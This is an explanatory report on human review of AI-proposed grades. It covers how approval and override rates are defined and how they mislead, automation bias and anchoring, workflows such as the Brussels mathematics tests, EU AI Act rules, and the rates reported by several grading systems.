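# Human approval of AI-generated grades: what approval rates show about reliability and where they fail

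## Background: AI grading, human review and the approval rate

AI grading means using a computer model, now usually a large language model, to mark student work. In many systems, a teacher or examiner then decides whether to accept the model's mark.

For example, a student writes a 600-word essay on whether a town should close its main street to cars. The teacher has a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each number of marks. This one has five criteria worth two marks each. The model receives the essay and the rubric and returns 5 out of 10, with a short comment that the argument is clear but the paragraphs are not in a logical order. The teacher reviews the proposed grade and can approve it, change it, or reject it and mark the essay from scratch.

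The mark of 5 is a sum of smaller judgements. *OASIS* (Shakur, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a grading platform at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, follows one criterion, organisation, from the rubric to the finished mark. Work with no discernible structure earns 0, work with some structure in which a reader struggles to find key information earns 1, and work with clear sections and a logical flow earns 2. The model first writes a free-form assessment, and a second step sorts that text into evidence from the student's work, a rationale and a score. A reviewer may therefore see a total, a judgement on each criterion with reasons, and written feedback for the student.

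The reasons a model gives for a score may not reflect the process that produced it, according to research cited in Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual. A sensible-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence that the 5 is right.

People in the field call this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a person can change the model's output before the decision is final. The term covers very different amounts of human work. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes FeedbackWriter, in which the model finds the passages relevant to each rubric item, decides whether the essay meets it and drafts feedback. Teaching assistants then accept or reject each judgement, and edit the feedback or write their own. Williamson discusses looser designs, in which experts monitor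 only the statistical properties of the marks, and considers it an open question for regulators whether this still counts as a human in the loop.

In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, describes building a classroom tool that could at first return a grade and comment to a student before any teacher had seen them. Swanson removed the feature after a student came up, pleased about an encouraging comment that Swanson had never seen. The tool now shows every draft on a dashboard, where the teacher can edit, override, reject or return it. Swanson insists that review "can't mean glancing at a score and clicking approve." However, a dashboard of this kind can record that a teacher clicked approve much more easily than whether the teacher checked the draft.

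### What the rate counts

The approval rate is the share of reviewed AI-proposed scores that reviewers leave unchanged. The override rate is the share they change or reject, so the two add up to 100%. If a teacher reviews 80 scores and changes 12, the override rate is 15% and the approval rate is 85%.

That looks simple enough, but almost every word in the definition leaves room for a choice. Suppose the teacher has 200 of these essays. The teacher opens 80 and accepts the other 120 in one batch without opening them. Among the 80, the teacher raises or lowers the total by one mark on eight essays (one criterion each) and by two marks on four essays (two criteria each). On four more, the teacher adds a mark on one criterion and takes one off another, so the total stays the same. On a further 20 the teacher leaves every mark alone and rewrites part of the comment. These invented figures give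 at least five approval rates:

| What counts as approved | Out of | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total mark unchanged | 200 essays released | 94% |
| Total mark unchanged | 80 essays opened | 85% |
| Total mark moved by one mark at most | 80 essays opened | 95% |
| Criterion score unchanged | 400 criterion scores in the opened essays | 94% |
| No change to total, criteria or comment | 80 essays opened | 55% |

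All five are honest descriptions of the same afternoon's work. Someone promoting the system could choose 95%, and a sceptic could choose 55%.

The choice of denominator probably distorts the approval rate most, because it can include work that nobody looked at. OASIS stores each criterion score in one of three states: pending, accepted, or "reviewed", which on that platform means that a person overrode the machine's score. Evaluators can also bulk-accept scores they regard as high-confidence, so an "accepted" score may not have been examined individually. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), which describes a marking system on the study platform Studitory, calculates its override rate over all the answers the system processed. The paper acknowledges that the logs don't show whether users who left a mark unchanged agreed with it.

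Approvals of scores and approvals of comments also need separate counts. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analyses a platform called Tutoria, where the teacher labels a short answer correct, partially correct or incorrect, and a model drafts a comment from that label. The teacher then accepts, edits or rewrites the draft, and any change to the text counts as a revision. Because the teacher has already marked the answer, acceptance applies only to the wording of the feedback and is not evidence of whether a model can mark. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes secondary teachers trying out classroom AI. Many found the model's scores out of line with their own rubrics and often adjusted or ignored them, but still valued the written comments as a first draft. In those classrooms, the approval rate could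 be much higher for comments than for scores.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial of FeedbackWriter in a large undergraduate course, includes an example of a small edit, in which a teaching assistant kept the model's comment and added a hint about "the type of good". This is a revision if any change to the text counts, but not if only changed marks count. Counting only changed marks is better for judging the accuracy of scores, because the hint improved the teaching without changing the mark.

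Pooling approvals across teachers also hides differences between them. Borchers and colleagues found that editing habits varied widely, with some teachers never changing a draft and others changing most of them. Suppose one teacher reviews 90 scores and approves them all, while another reviews 10 and approves two. The pooled approval rate is 92%, but the average of the two teachers' rates is 60%. The pooled rate mostly reflects the first teacher, who may have had an easy set of essays or may have approved the scores without reading the essays.

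An approval rate also differs from an agreement rate, though the two can look alike when reported. A teacher who approves a grade has already seen the AI's score, while an agreement rate compares that score with one a person gave through blind marking, which means scoring the work without seeing the AI's score or another marker's.

### Consistency, accuracy and validity

Organisations usually offer a high approval rate as evidence that a grading system is "reliable", and that word has a loose history. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Tom Bramley, who found discussions of marking quality using reliability, accuracy, agreement, consistency, correlation and several other terms, often without tying them to a precise definition. Bramley keeps "reliability" for a whole set of marks. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of test scores, it is a ratio:

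reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

In test theory, reliability is the ratio of the variance in students' true scores to the variance in their marks. A student's true score is the average the student would get over endless repetitions of the test and its marking. The ratio is 1 if every difference between students' marks reflects a difference in their true scores, and 0 if the differences are all noise. People who call a grading tool reliable tend to mean that it is consistent, accurate or valid, and hardly ever mean this ratio. A reviewer's approval of a grade bears differently on each of those three qualities.

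Consistency means that the same work gets the same score each time. If the street essay gets a 5 today, it should get a 5 again when the teacher resubmits it tomorrow. Older scoring engines, which calculate a mark from measured features of the text, return the same score every time. Williamson notes that large language models may not, partly because their output has built-in randomness and partly because the companies that own them may update them without notice. The direct test is to score the same work twice and compare the results. Approvals cannot replace that test because the teacher normally sees only one score, and might have approved a 6 just as readily if the model had returned one.

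*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) treats agreement with an expert and consistency across runs as separate requirements, because a model can make the same grading mistakes on every run.

Accuracy means that the score matches a defensible standard. When the only correct answer is "oxygen", a mark for "nitrogen" is clearly an error. Essays are harder to judge because, as Williamson points out, there may be a range of legitimate marks where marking involves subjective judgement. An exam board can name the principal examiner's mark as the "definitive" one, but this is a decision about authority, and Williamson prefers to speak of a marker's *agreement* with the examiner in such cases.

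To count wrong scores, someone must therefore choose a reference mark to compare each score with and a tolerance, which is the largest difference between the two that is still acceptable. Suppose the principal examiner gives the street essay 6 and the model gives it 5. The model's score is acceptable if the tolerance is one mark, but an error if it is zero. A system's error rate, the share of its scores that are wrong before any review, can therefore change a good deal with the tolerance even when the model stays the same.

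A score is valid if it measures what the test's designers intend it to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the example of a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would nearly always agree on the score, but it would reveal little about how well a child writes. Their extreme case is an AI that in effect measures only the length of an essay. Its results would be highly reproducible, and they might even track human marks for a while if the better writers in the class happened to write more. Williamson also argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, partly because a machine's marks can correlate strongly with people's marks while depending on different features of the text.

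Teachers who approve AI grades can't easily catch this kind of fault. They usually compare the score with the rubric. If the rubric rewards the wrong things, a careful teacher and a model that follows the rubric will reach the same unhelpful score, and the approval will be correct by the rubric's standard. A model that rewards length is also hard to spot one essay at a time, because a high mark for any one long essay may look plausible. The pattern appears only when someone compares many essays and looks for what the high-scoring ones have in common.

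### What an approval records

Of the three properties, an approval rate seems best suited to support accuracy. A qualified person looked at each approved score and let it stand, which sounds like evidence that the score is correct.

For the street essay, the log contains only a 5 and the word "approved". The entry would be the same if the teacher read the essay closely and would have given it 5 anyway, or thought it was worth 6 but decided that one mark was not worth changing. It would also be the same if the teacher read only the model's comment and found it sensible, or accepted the whole batch at the end of a long evening.

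An approval records what a reviewer did after seeing the AI's score, so an approval rate depends on both how accurate the scores are and how well the reviewer checks them. If a teacher reviews a hundred scores and rejects ten that are wrong, the approval rate is 90% whether those ten were the only wrong scores or another thirty were wrong too. In the second case, thirty students keep a wrong mark that the teacher approved.

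Overrides are no more reliable than approvals as evidence of a model's accuracy. A teacher who changes a score may be correcting the model or replacing a good mark with a worse one. A low override rate can come from an excellent model or from a reviewer who does not check the grades, and a high one from a poor model or from a teacher with unusual standards.

Automation bias and anchoring make the mixture harder to separate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as "the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations". Anchoring occurs when a number a person has already seen pulls their own number towards it. It can distort overrides as well as approvals. For example, a teacher who would have given the essay 8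 without help might see the AI's 5, think it is low and raise it to 6. The log would record a human correction, but the mark would still be two points below the teacher's unaided grade.

Even a diligent teacher may have reason to check AI grades only briefly. The education technology body Jisc runs a marking pilot with UK colleges and universities. In a Jisc post about the pilot, *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026), Tom Moule describes the worry that the human might only scan the work and the AI's feedback before clicking "next". He first attributed this to a lack of diligence, but later saw a logic in it. The colleges were trying AI to reduce workload, which presupposes some trust in its output, and a teacher who re-marks every essay in full gives up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

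## How review-and-approve workflows govern AI grading

Before a teacher approves an AI's mark, other people have written the rubric, judged the model good enough to use, and chosen what the review screen displays. These decisions limit what the teacher is likely to notice. After the approval, someone also has to decide what happens if the student objects.

A workflow at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in Belgium illustrates many of these decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes six short tests in two undergraduate mathematics courses. In each test, students had ten minutes to solve two exercises by hand under supervision. The stakes were low because the six tests together could add at most one point to a final exam mark out of 20.

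### From rubric to appeal

Institutions divide the work differently, but the steps usually come in the order below. The last column lists what someone would need to reconstruct a disputed mark.

| Step | Who decides | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Teacher or exam board | The version of the rubric behind each mark |
| Trial scoring | Course leader or exam board | The sample, reference marks, tolerance, results and model version |
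| AI score | The model, under settings that staff choose | Every score and explanation, before anyone changes it |
| Review | Teacher or examiner | The reviewer's name, time spent, final mark and reason for any change |
| Release | Teacher or institution | The date, the mark and what students were told about the use of AI |
| Appeal | Someone with the power to change the mark | The new mark, the reason and a link to the original AI score |

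In Brussels, the instructors wrote a full solution to each question and a grading key that divided ten points among the steps. The key needed more revision than any other part of the system. An early version for a question about limits gave four of the ten points for "factoring correctly". The model awarded credit whenever any factorisation appeared in a student's work, even if it did nothing to solve the problem. It also tended to look for an expression that resembled the right answer and could then give full marks to an incomplete solution. In response, the instructors split solutions into steps worth two or three points, listed acceptable alternative methods, and replaced phrases such as "partial credit" with concrete conditions.

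Trial scoring means running the model on a sample before its marks count. The Brussels team used a pilot test to get students used to the answer sheet and to check whether the language of the grading key affected the scores, because the two courses are taught in different languages. The scores under the two languages agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.97. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the weighted version counts large differences between marks more heavily than small ones. The language therefore made little difference, but the model could still have made the same errors in both. To establish accuracy, a trial also needs marks from people who have not seen the model's. The trial needs repeating when staff rewrite the prompt or the company updates the model, because the old results came from a system that the school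 no longer uses.

For the live tests, software scanned the sheets, cropped each answer into its own image and removed anything that identified the student. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then marked every answer five times, because its output varies from run to run. The instructors took the highest of the five scores as the provisional mark, reasoning that marking a student too low usually does more harm than marking too high. If the five runs gave 6, 6, 7, 6 and 9, the system would propose a 9.

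The software flagged answers whose five scores differed widely, but the team found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real mistakes. In Brussels every score went to a person, but the lack of a reliable threshold is a problem for any system that sends only the uncertain ones.

The grader received a short report with the student's answer, the five scores, the flag, the provisional mark and the model's reasoning, and either accepted the mark or overruled it. Showing all five scores is useful because a grader who sees only a 9 has no reason to doubt it, but would if they also saw four scores near 6. If the final mark overwrites the AI's proposal in the log, nobody can later calculate an override rate or tell whether graders raised or lowered marks.

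Release and appeal get less attention than scoring, though they determine what a student can do about a wrong mark. Swanson, the engineering teacher who built a classroom grading tool, advises telling students that AI drafts the grades and comments and the teacher reviews them, rather than only that "AI may be used". If a student contests a grade, the teacher re-grades the work by hand. A few times the tool took off points for work it missed, usually because a screenshot cut off the edge of the page or the writing was faint. Swanson restored the points when the students complained. Swanson has also noticed that students challenge the AI much more readily than they challenge the teacher.

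Appeals mostly catch marks that are too low, because few students complain that their mark is too high. In Brussels, when Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared the highest of the five AI scores with the marks of two human graders, the AI scores that fell outside the human range were mostly above it. A low number of appeals in such a system would therefore be weak evidence that few marks were too generous.

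### Time saved and agreement in the Brussels tests

The Brussels team also studied six experienced graders, who each marked two questions. Two graders independently marked the same 30 answers to each question. One graded first without AI and then with the model's provisional score and reasoning displayed, while the other worked in the opposite order. Everyone practised on 15 other answers before the timing began.

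Grading with the AI took about 23% less time on average. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 41%. The paper's introduction puts the reduction at about 16%. Two graders were slower with the AI when they used it before grading by hand, perhaps because they were still learning the new layout.

The agreement results look good for the model. On three of the six questions, both graders agreed more closely with GPT-5.1 (kappa between 0.87 and 0.91) than with each other when they worked without it (0.70 to 0.84). On another question, the graders agreed more closely with each other (0.96) than with the model (0.87 and 0.91). The lowest figure, 0.50, came from a question on which both graders had applied a step that was not in the grading key. These figures use the median of the five AI scores, whereas the provisional mark shown to the graders was the maximum.

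But the graders in the AI condition saw the model's score before giving their own, so some of the agreement may be anchoring. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with anchoring. Several graders said they felt more consistent and confident with the AI, as one would also expect if they were following it.

The marks that graders gave without the AI are better evidence. They typically differed from GPT-5.1's marks by one point out of ten, about as much as they differed from each other. This suggests that, for short mathematics questions with a detailed key, the model's mark is typically about as close to a grader's as another grader's would be.

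The model occasionally made larger mistakes than the graders did. About 3% of the comparisons between a person and GPT-5.1 showed a bigger gap than any between two people, and the team says human review exists to catch these cases. But where the grader had seen the model's score, a large gap appears in the data only if the grader rejected that score. If the model gave 9 to an answer worth 3 and the grader accepted the 9, the data would show perfect agreement, so the 3% figure doesn't measure how many large errors the graders missed.

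### Who scores first

In Brussels, the AI scored first and a person then approved or changed the score. This is the quickest arrangement and probably the easiest to get people to accept. But when a teacher approves the AI's score of 5 for an essay about closing a main street, the approval doesn't show what the teacher would have given the essay without seeing the AI's score.

A school can have teachers mark each essay before they see the AI's mark instead of after. For example, a teacher enters a 7, then sees the AI's 5 and can keep the 7 or revise it. The log then holds the teacher's unaided mark, the AI's mark and the final mark, so the school can count how often teachers move towards the AI's mark and check whether those changes made the marks better or worse.

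*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool from Data61, a research group within Australia's national science agency, for evaluating documents such as grant proposals and academic papers. Reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and gives the AI's justification for each criterion with excerpts from the document. Reviewers can flag faulty reasoning, and an audit log records their decisions.

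The rule is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the tool only on a simulated review of a single research paper. They do not test whether the rule makes final judgements more accurate, and grading many student essays puts different pressures on a reviewer. A tired teacher could enter a rough number just to see the AI's answer. The rule also takes more time. The designers note that the AI's explanations let reviewers verify its claims without redoing the whole evaluation, but under this rule reviewers have already done their own evaluation.

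In a third arrangement, the teacher and the model mark each essay independently, so the teacher can't drift towards the AI's mark. Software then compares the two marks and applies a rule. For example, if the tolerance is one mark and the teacher gives the essay 7 but the model gives it 5, the essay goes to a senior examiner. The comparison produces an agreement rate instead of an approval rate, but it still misses any error that the teacher and the model share.

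Marking every answer without seeing the AI's scores removes most of the time saving, but an institution can do this for a sample and use ordinary approval for the rest. The sample would need to be random, because teachers who choose which essays to mark blind may pick the short ones. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had teaching assistants mark a random subset of answers blind to check whether the AI was an unreliable anchor.

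### Rules that call for human review

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for this kind of system. It places stricter requirements on high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring as an example. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes.

Whether a tool falls under that entry depends on how its marks are used. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify grading tools as high-risk if they determine a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts towards one, but not if they only give feedback during learning. Under that reading, even the Brussels tests would probably qualify, because they could add a point to the exam mark.

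A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding an approval button. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider can't make the system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Commission treats human review as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, not as evidence that they are safe.

Whether the AI grades before or after the teacher can still affect its classification. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page classifies a tool that proposes grades as high-risk, but exempts one that checks instructors' past grading for unusual patterns and refers them to a person to investigate. The exempt tool doesn't propose a mark for anyone to approve. A tool that marks every essay after the teacher has finished falls between these examples. The exemption does not apply if a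 system profiles students, meaning that it automatically processes their personal data to evaluate them, and the Commission expects educational systems to do this often.

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of "automation bias".

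Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a teacher can have it and still approve forty essays too quickly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch. It generally requires at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification separately, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for grades. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a school, the context includes a teacher's marking load and deadlines, which the software provider does not control.

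None of these duties applies to grading tools yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law adopted in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also softens a duty that affects reviewers more directly. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

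Williamson leaves it to regulators, such as Ofqual in England, to decide whether statistical monitoring alone counts as human review. An exam board that relied on such monitoring alone would have no approval rate for individual scores, because nobody would approve them one by one.

Under New York City's public school guidance, as Swanson describes it, AI must not replace educators' decisions. Singapore's Ministry of Education has built its own marking tool, Markly, which geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can now use. Some secondary schools are piloting it in other subjects. In *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026), a ministry spokesperson says that teachers review, edit or reject Markly's suggestions before students receive any feedback, and "remain responsible for all feedback shared". The ministry will assess the pilot before deciding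 how schools should use the tool.

One English teacher in the pilot, Ghazali Abdul Wahab, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that Markly could imitate his marking style. His class then wrote six drafts of one piece, which he says takes three weeks with the tool and would take most of a term without it. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off because he wants students to concentrate on improving their work. He grades the work at the end without AI. A missed error therefore produces a bad suggestion that he or the student can still correct in the next draft, and it does not directly change a final grade.

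### Responsibility and error detection

The ministry's statement about Markly covers who is responsible for the feedback, not how many of the tool's mistakes teachers catch. Policies on human review often conflate the two.

Requiring a named teacher to approve each grade has some benefits that don't depend on how accurate the review is. The student knows whom to ask about the grade, the teacher has the authority to change it, and the school can't dismiss a complaint by blaming the software. These benefits remain even if the teacher approves every score in a term without finding an error, and they are good reasons to require approval, particularly for grades that affect a student's future.

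Swanson writes that when a student asks why they got a grade, the answer cannot be "Because the system said so." A teacher who approved the grade without reading the essay has no better answer, at least until they read it.

An institution that relies on reviewers to catch AI grading errors has to test whether they do, by measuring how many of the wrong scores they change. A policy that tells reviewers to be careful doesn't provide that evidence. Workload alone can make it implausible that they catch errors. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor with 50 students who reads a 1,500-word essay from each and writes 200 words of feedback has to process 85,000 words. If the log shows that the instructor approved all 50 AI grades in an hour, that leaves 72 seconds per essay. The instructor would have had to read 1,250 words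 a minute, with no time left to consider the mark. The instructor would still be responsible for the grades, but the school would have no good reason to believe that anyone had checked them.

This can be unfair to the instructor as well as the students. If a school buys a tool to save time, sets a workload that depends on the time saved, and then holds the instructor responsible for every missed error, it shifts the blame without doing much to reduce the errors. A school that expects reviewers to catch mistakes has to give them time to do so.

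### How approval rates enter decisions

An approval rate can influence a school's decisions before its own teachers have reviewed anything. Copeland notes that companies behind learning platforms already advertise built-in AI grading tools. A vendor could tell a university that teachers elsewhere approve 96% of the tool's scores. That figure would be relevant if those teachers opened the work, marked similar assignments and used the same version of the model. It would be nearly irrelevant if it came from one-line quiz answers and the university wanted to grade history essays. The vendor should also be able to supply a comparison with blind marks, and a buyer could reasonably require that in the contract.

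Once the tool is in use, a dashboard can show the approval rate, which works fairly well as an alarm. If approvals fall from 92% to 70% in the week after a model update, someone should look into it. A steady 92% is harder to interpret, and the rate becomes even less informative if managers use it to judge staff. A teacher who overrides 30% of scores may look difficult or slow next to colleagues who override 5%, and the easiest way to stop standing out is to approve more.

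The riskiest use of the approval rate is to justify less review. An exam board might see that examiners approved 97% of scores last year and decide that they now need to check only one in ten. If the examiners approved that many because they were hurried and missed most of the errors, the board would be reducing checks on the basis of poor checking.

Checking fewer scores can even appear to improve the results. Examiners now check 100 of the 1,000 scores and change three, so the approval rate among those is still 97%. If the dashboard counts the other 900 as approved because nobody changed them, the rate rises to 99.7%. Before reducing the checks, the board could have examiners mark a random sample of the same year's scripts without seeing the model's scores. This would give an estimate of the model's errors that does not depend on how carefully examiners had been approving its scores.

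## Approval and override rates that grading systems report

Few AI grading systems have a published override rate, and the published rates range from about 3% to 64%. The lowest is from Studitory, a website where students practise for the Higher School Certificate, the main school-leaving qualification in New South Wales. *CoGrader* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest, from a study of a research prototype for grading project reports. (A commercial grading product with the same name is a different system.) The rate for FeedbackWriter, a University of Michigan tool that judges essays against a rubric, falls in between. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports that rate from a trial in a large economics course.

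| System | Who could make changes | What the rate covers | What counts as a change | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studitory | Unidentified users | 3,166 practice answers | Manually overriding the mark | 2.91% |
| FeedbackWriter | 11 teaching assistants | 24,270 judgements on 703 essays | Flipping a rubric item between "met" and "missing" | 11.3% |
| CoGrader prototype | 12 paid instructors and teaching assistants | Scores and comments on five project reports, for subjective criteria only | Adjusting or overriding a score or comment | 64.09% |

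CoGrader and Studitory had different reviewers doing different jobs, and an override meant something different in each case. CoGrader's override rate in the table is about twenty times Studitory's, but that doesn't show that its output was wrong twenty times as often.

### Who could change a mark, and which marks counted

The Studitory figure covers 31 January to 7 March 2026, just after the marking engine went live. The platform processed 3,166 answers in those weeks, and someone overrode the marks on 92 of them. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* does not identify who, so it could have been students, tutors or the company's staff. The site had more than 5,700 registered students at the time, and in the forum post *Studitory*, Phil, who runs the site, describes students tracking their progress through "self-review".

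Who reviewed the marks matters, because a student has little reason to correct a practice mark that doesn't count towards anything, and may not know the subject well enough to notice that the mark is wrong. A tutor would be a better judge, but there is no evidence that tutors looked at these answers. The marking engine can run without anyone checking it, so many of the 3,166 answers may have had no reviewer.

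The number of marks is also uncertain, because the logs for the same dates contain only 544 AI marking entries and the paper does not explain the gap. One entry may cover several answers, or the AI may have marked only some of them. If it marked only 544 answers and all 92 overrides were among them, the override rate would be 17%. Nobody recorded why any mark was changed, so some changes could be corrections and others could be students giving themselves an extra mark.

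CoGrader's 64.09% override rate has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the scores that instructors were most willing to trust. Before grading, each instructor chose criteria and sorted them into two groups, automatic and reference. The automatic criteria were objective, such as whether a report covers the required content, and instructors could rely on the AI's score for them. The reference criteria were subjective, such as originality, and instructors made the final decision using the AI's score only as a reference. The 64.09% covers only the reference criteria, which averaged 5.8 per report, compared with 4.5 automatic criteria. If instructors left every automatic result alone and each criterion counted equally, the override rate across all criteria would be about 36%.

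Chen and colleagues also combine scores and comments in one rate. Suppose each criterion came with one score and one comment, counted separately. If instructors changed 64% of these items overall, they could have changed anywhere from 28% to 100% of the scores, depending on how many comments they rewrote.

Some published percentages can be mistaken for approval rates. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington pilot in which 19 teachers tried an AI grading platform in 33 classrooms, with 936 pieces of student work. The median share of submitted work that received an AI score was 92.2%. Either teachers or students could start the AI grading, and the study does not report how many scores teachers later changed.

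Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, studied six assessors at an Australian university who marked trainee teachers' portfolios. The researchers asked the assessors to form their own view before seeing the AI's. The AI's feedback closely matched the assessors' in 52% of judgements, and in another 26% the two reached a similar overall view but emphasised different evidence. Their conclusions differed in 15%, and in the remaining 7% the AI had found evidence that the assessors did not mention. These figures measure agreement in written feedback, not how often assessors changed the AI's suggestions, so the 15% is not comparable with the override rates in the table.

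### How much work a change takes

In FeedbackWriter, a model judges about 35 rubric items per essay as met or missing, and each judgement stands unless a teaching assistant reverses it. The assistants kept 88.7% of the judgements. This rate can depend on the design of the screen, because a judgement left untouched counts as approved.

The model also drafts a comment for every rubric item, but the box for the final comment starts empty, and the assistant has to click to insert the draft. The assistants inserted 3,141 AI comments, which was 51% of all the comments they gave students but only about 13% of the model's drafts. Most of the unused drafts were probably not bad, since an assistant who wants to make nine points about an essay has no use for 35 comments. Still, the same assistants reading the same essays kept 89% of the model's judgements and only about 13% of its draft comments, and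 part of the reason must be that the judgements were kept by default.

The assistants edited 806 (18%) of the comments they inserted from the AI or from a bank of comments from earlier semesters. They added hints and often cut explanations they thought students would skip.

People also leave mistakes alone when they see little value in correcting them. FeedbackWriter highlights the sentences relevant to each rubric item, and the assistants could move misplaced highlights. They did so 11 times in 703 essays, so the implied approval rate for highlights was well over 99%. The assistants said in interviews that once they had found the relevant passage, they saw little value in fixing the highlight. They did correct the judgements, because they used those to work out students' scores.

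A teacher can also ignore a score, which takes even less effort than changing it. *AI as a Teaching Partner*, which staff of the company behind the platform co-wrote, reports that teachers in the Washington pilot often ignored the AI's scores. One marine biology teacher in the pilot set an assessment worth 10 points and found that the AI had marked some students out of 20. If teachers stop using the scores and enter grades somewhere else, the platform's log may contain no overrides. A low override rate could therefore result from teachers losing confidence in the tool.

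Thirteen teachers returned a survey on the pilot's AI-written comments. With answers weighted so that each teacher counted equally, 57% found the comments clear and useful, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. An override rate for comments would combine the last two groups, since a teacher might rewrite a comment because it is wrong or just unhelpful.

### Observation, stakes and time

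The CoGrader participants had unusually good reasons to make changes. They had come to test a new tool, the researchers were logging what they did, and they had 50 minutes to explore the system and grade five reports. All 12 said they reviewed nearly every AI comment before deciding what to do with it, and nine said they also checked most of the facts the AI cited for the automatic criteria. A teacher grading a full class on a deadline would probably check less and so change less, even if the AI's scores were no better.

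These studies provide little evidence that higher stakes make reviewers more careful. Participants in the CoGrader study changed most of what they saw, even though the grades had no consequences because the students had already received their marks the previous semester. The FeedbackWriter trial allows a closer comparison, because scores on first drafts were provisional while final drafts counted towards students' grades. The assistants flipped an average of 4.7 judgements per first draft and 4.4 per final draft on the first assignment, and 0.7 and 0.8 on the second.

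The difference between the two assignments was much larger. The FeedbackWriter team attributes it to the rubric, which the instructors had made more explicit for the second assignment. For example, the instructors replaced a requirement to discuss the policy choices "as discussed in class" with a list of the policies that would count. The trial swapped the groups halfway through, so different assistants used the AI each time, and the drop does not show that individual assistants grew careless. However, the two groups may have had different habits, and the essay topics also differed.

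The per-essay averages add up to about 1,990 flips, but the reported override rate of 11.3% is based on 2,747 corrected judgements. The paper does not reconcile the two counts. The lower count would give an override rate of about 8%.

Time is another likely influence. In the portfolio study, marking took an average of 79 minutes without AI and about 13 minutes with it. Ersozlu and colleagues caution that assessors marked a different portfolio in each condition and always did the AI-assisted one second. But assessors at the university typically spend three to four hours on a portfolio, and 13 minutes is little time to read one, form an independent view and check the AI's feedback against the evidence.

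The FeedbackWriter assistants, by contrast, spent about as long on each essay with AI as without it. That is disappointing for a university hoping to save money, but it makes it more plausible that they were still reading the essays. They told interviewers that they judged each rubric item themselves before checking the AI's judgement. Some of the time went into comments, though, since they averaged 286 words of feedback per essay with the AI and 157 without it.

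### Why the rates do not rank the systems by accuracy

Of the three systems, only FeedbackWriter has a substantial separate check of the same kind of judgement to compare with its approval rate. An expert spent more than 13 hours rating 60 essays from the course on 35 rubric items each. The AI matched the expert on 84.6% of the 2,100 judgements and disagreed on about 15%. The assistants changed 11% of the AI's judgements. The two figures are close, but they come from different sets of essays, and the study does not show whether the assistants changed the judgements that the expert would have changed.

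Reports of the results can easily lose this distinction. The University of Michigan article about the trial says the assistants "agreed with" about 88% of the AI's judgements. The research paper goes further and uses the 88.7% as evidence that its AI scorer can measure essay quality. This is partly circular, because the assistants could see the AI's judgement when they decided whether to keep it.

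The trial's main result was that students who received AI-assisted feedback revised their writing better than students whose feedback came from a person working without AI. The difference was half a standard deviation, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. Revisions improved more when assistants used more of the AI's constructive comments. But the scorer that measured the improvement followed the same rubric procedure as FeedbackWriter, so students may partly have learned to satisfy that procedure. The two groups did about equally well on a separate test of the economics, which people graded without knowing which feedback a student had received. The feedback may well have helped students revise, but this does not show that the 88.7% of judgements the assistants kept were correct.

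Studitory's low override rate does not guarantee that its marks are accurate. In a separate evaluation, its designers compared the marking engine with a human tutor on 37 economics questions. They also tried a simpler approach, giving GPT-5 the syllabus and a few marked examples, and it matched the tutor's marks more closely than their engine did. This is a rough test because the tutor was working under time pressure and made some mistakes.

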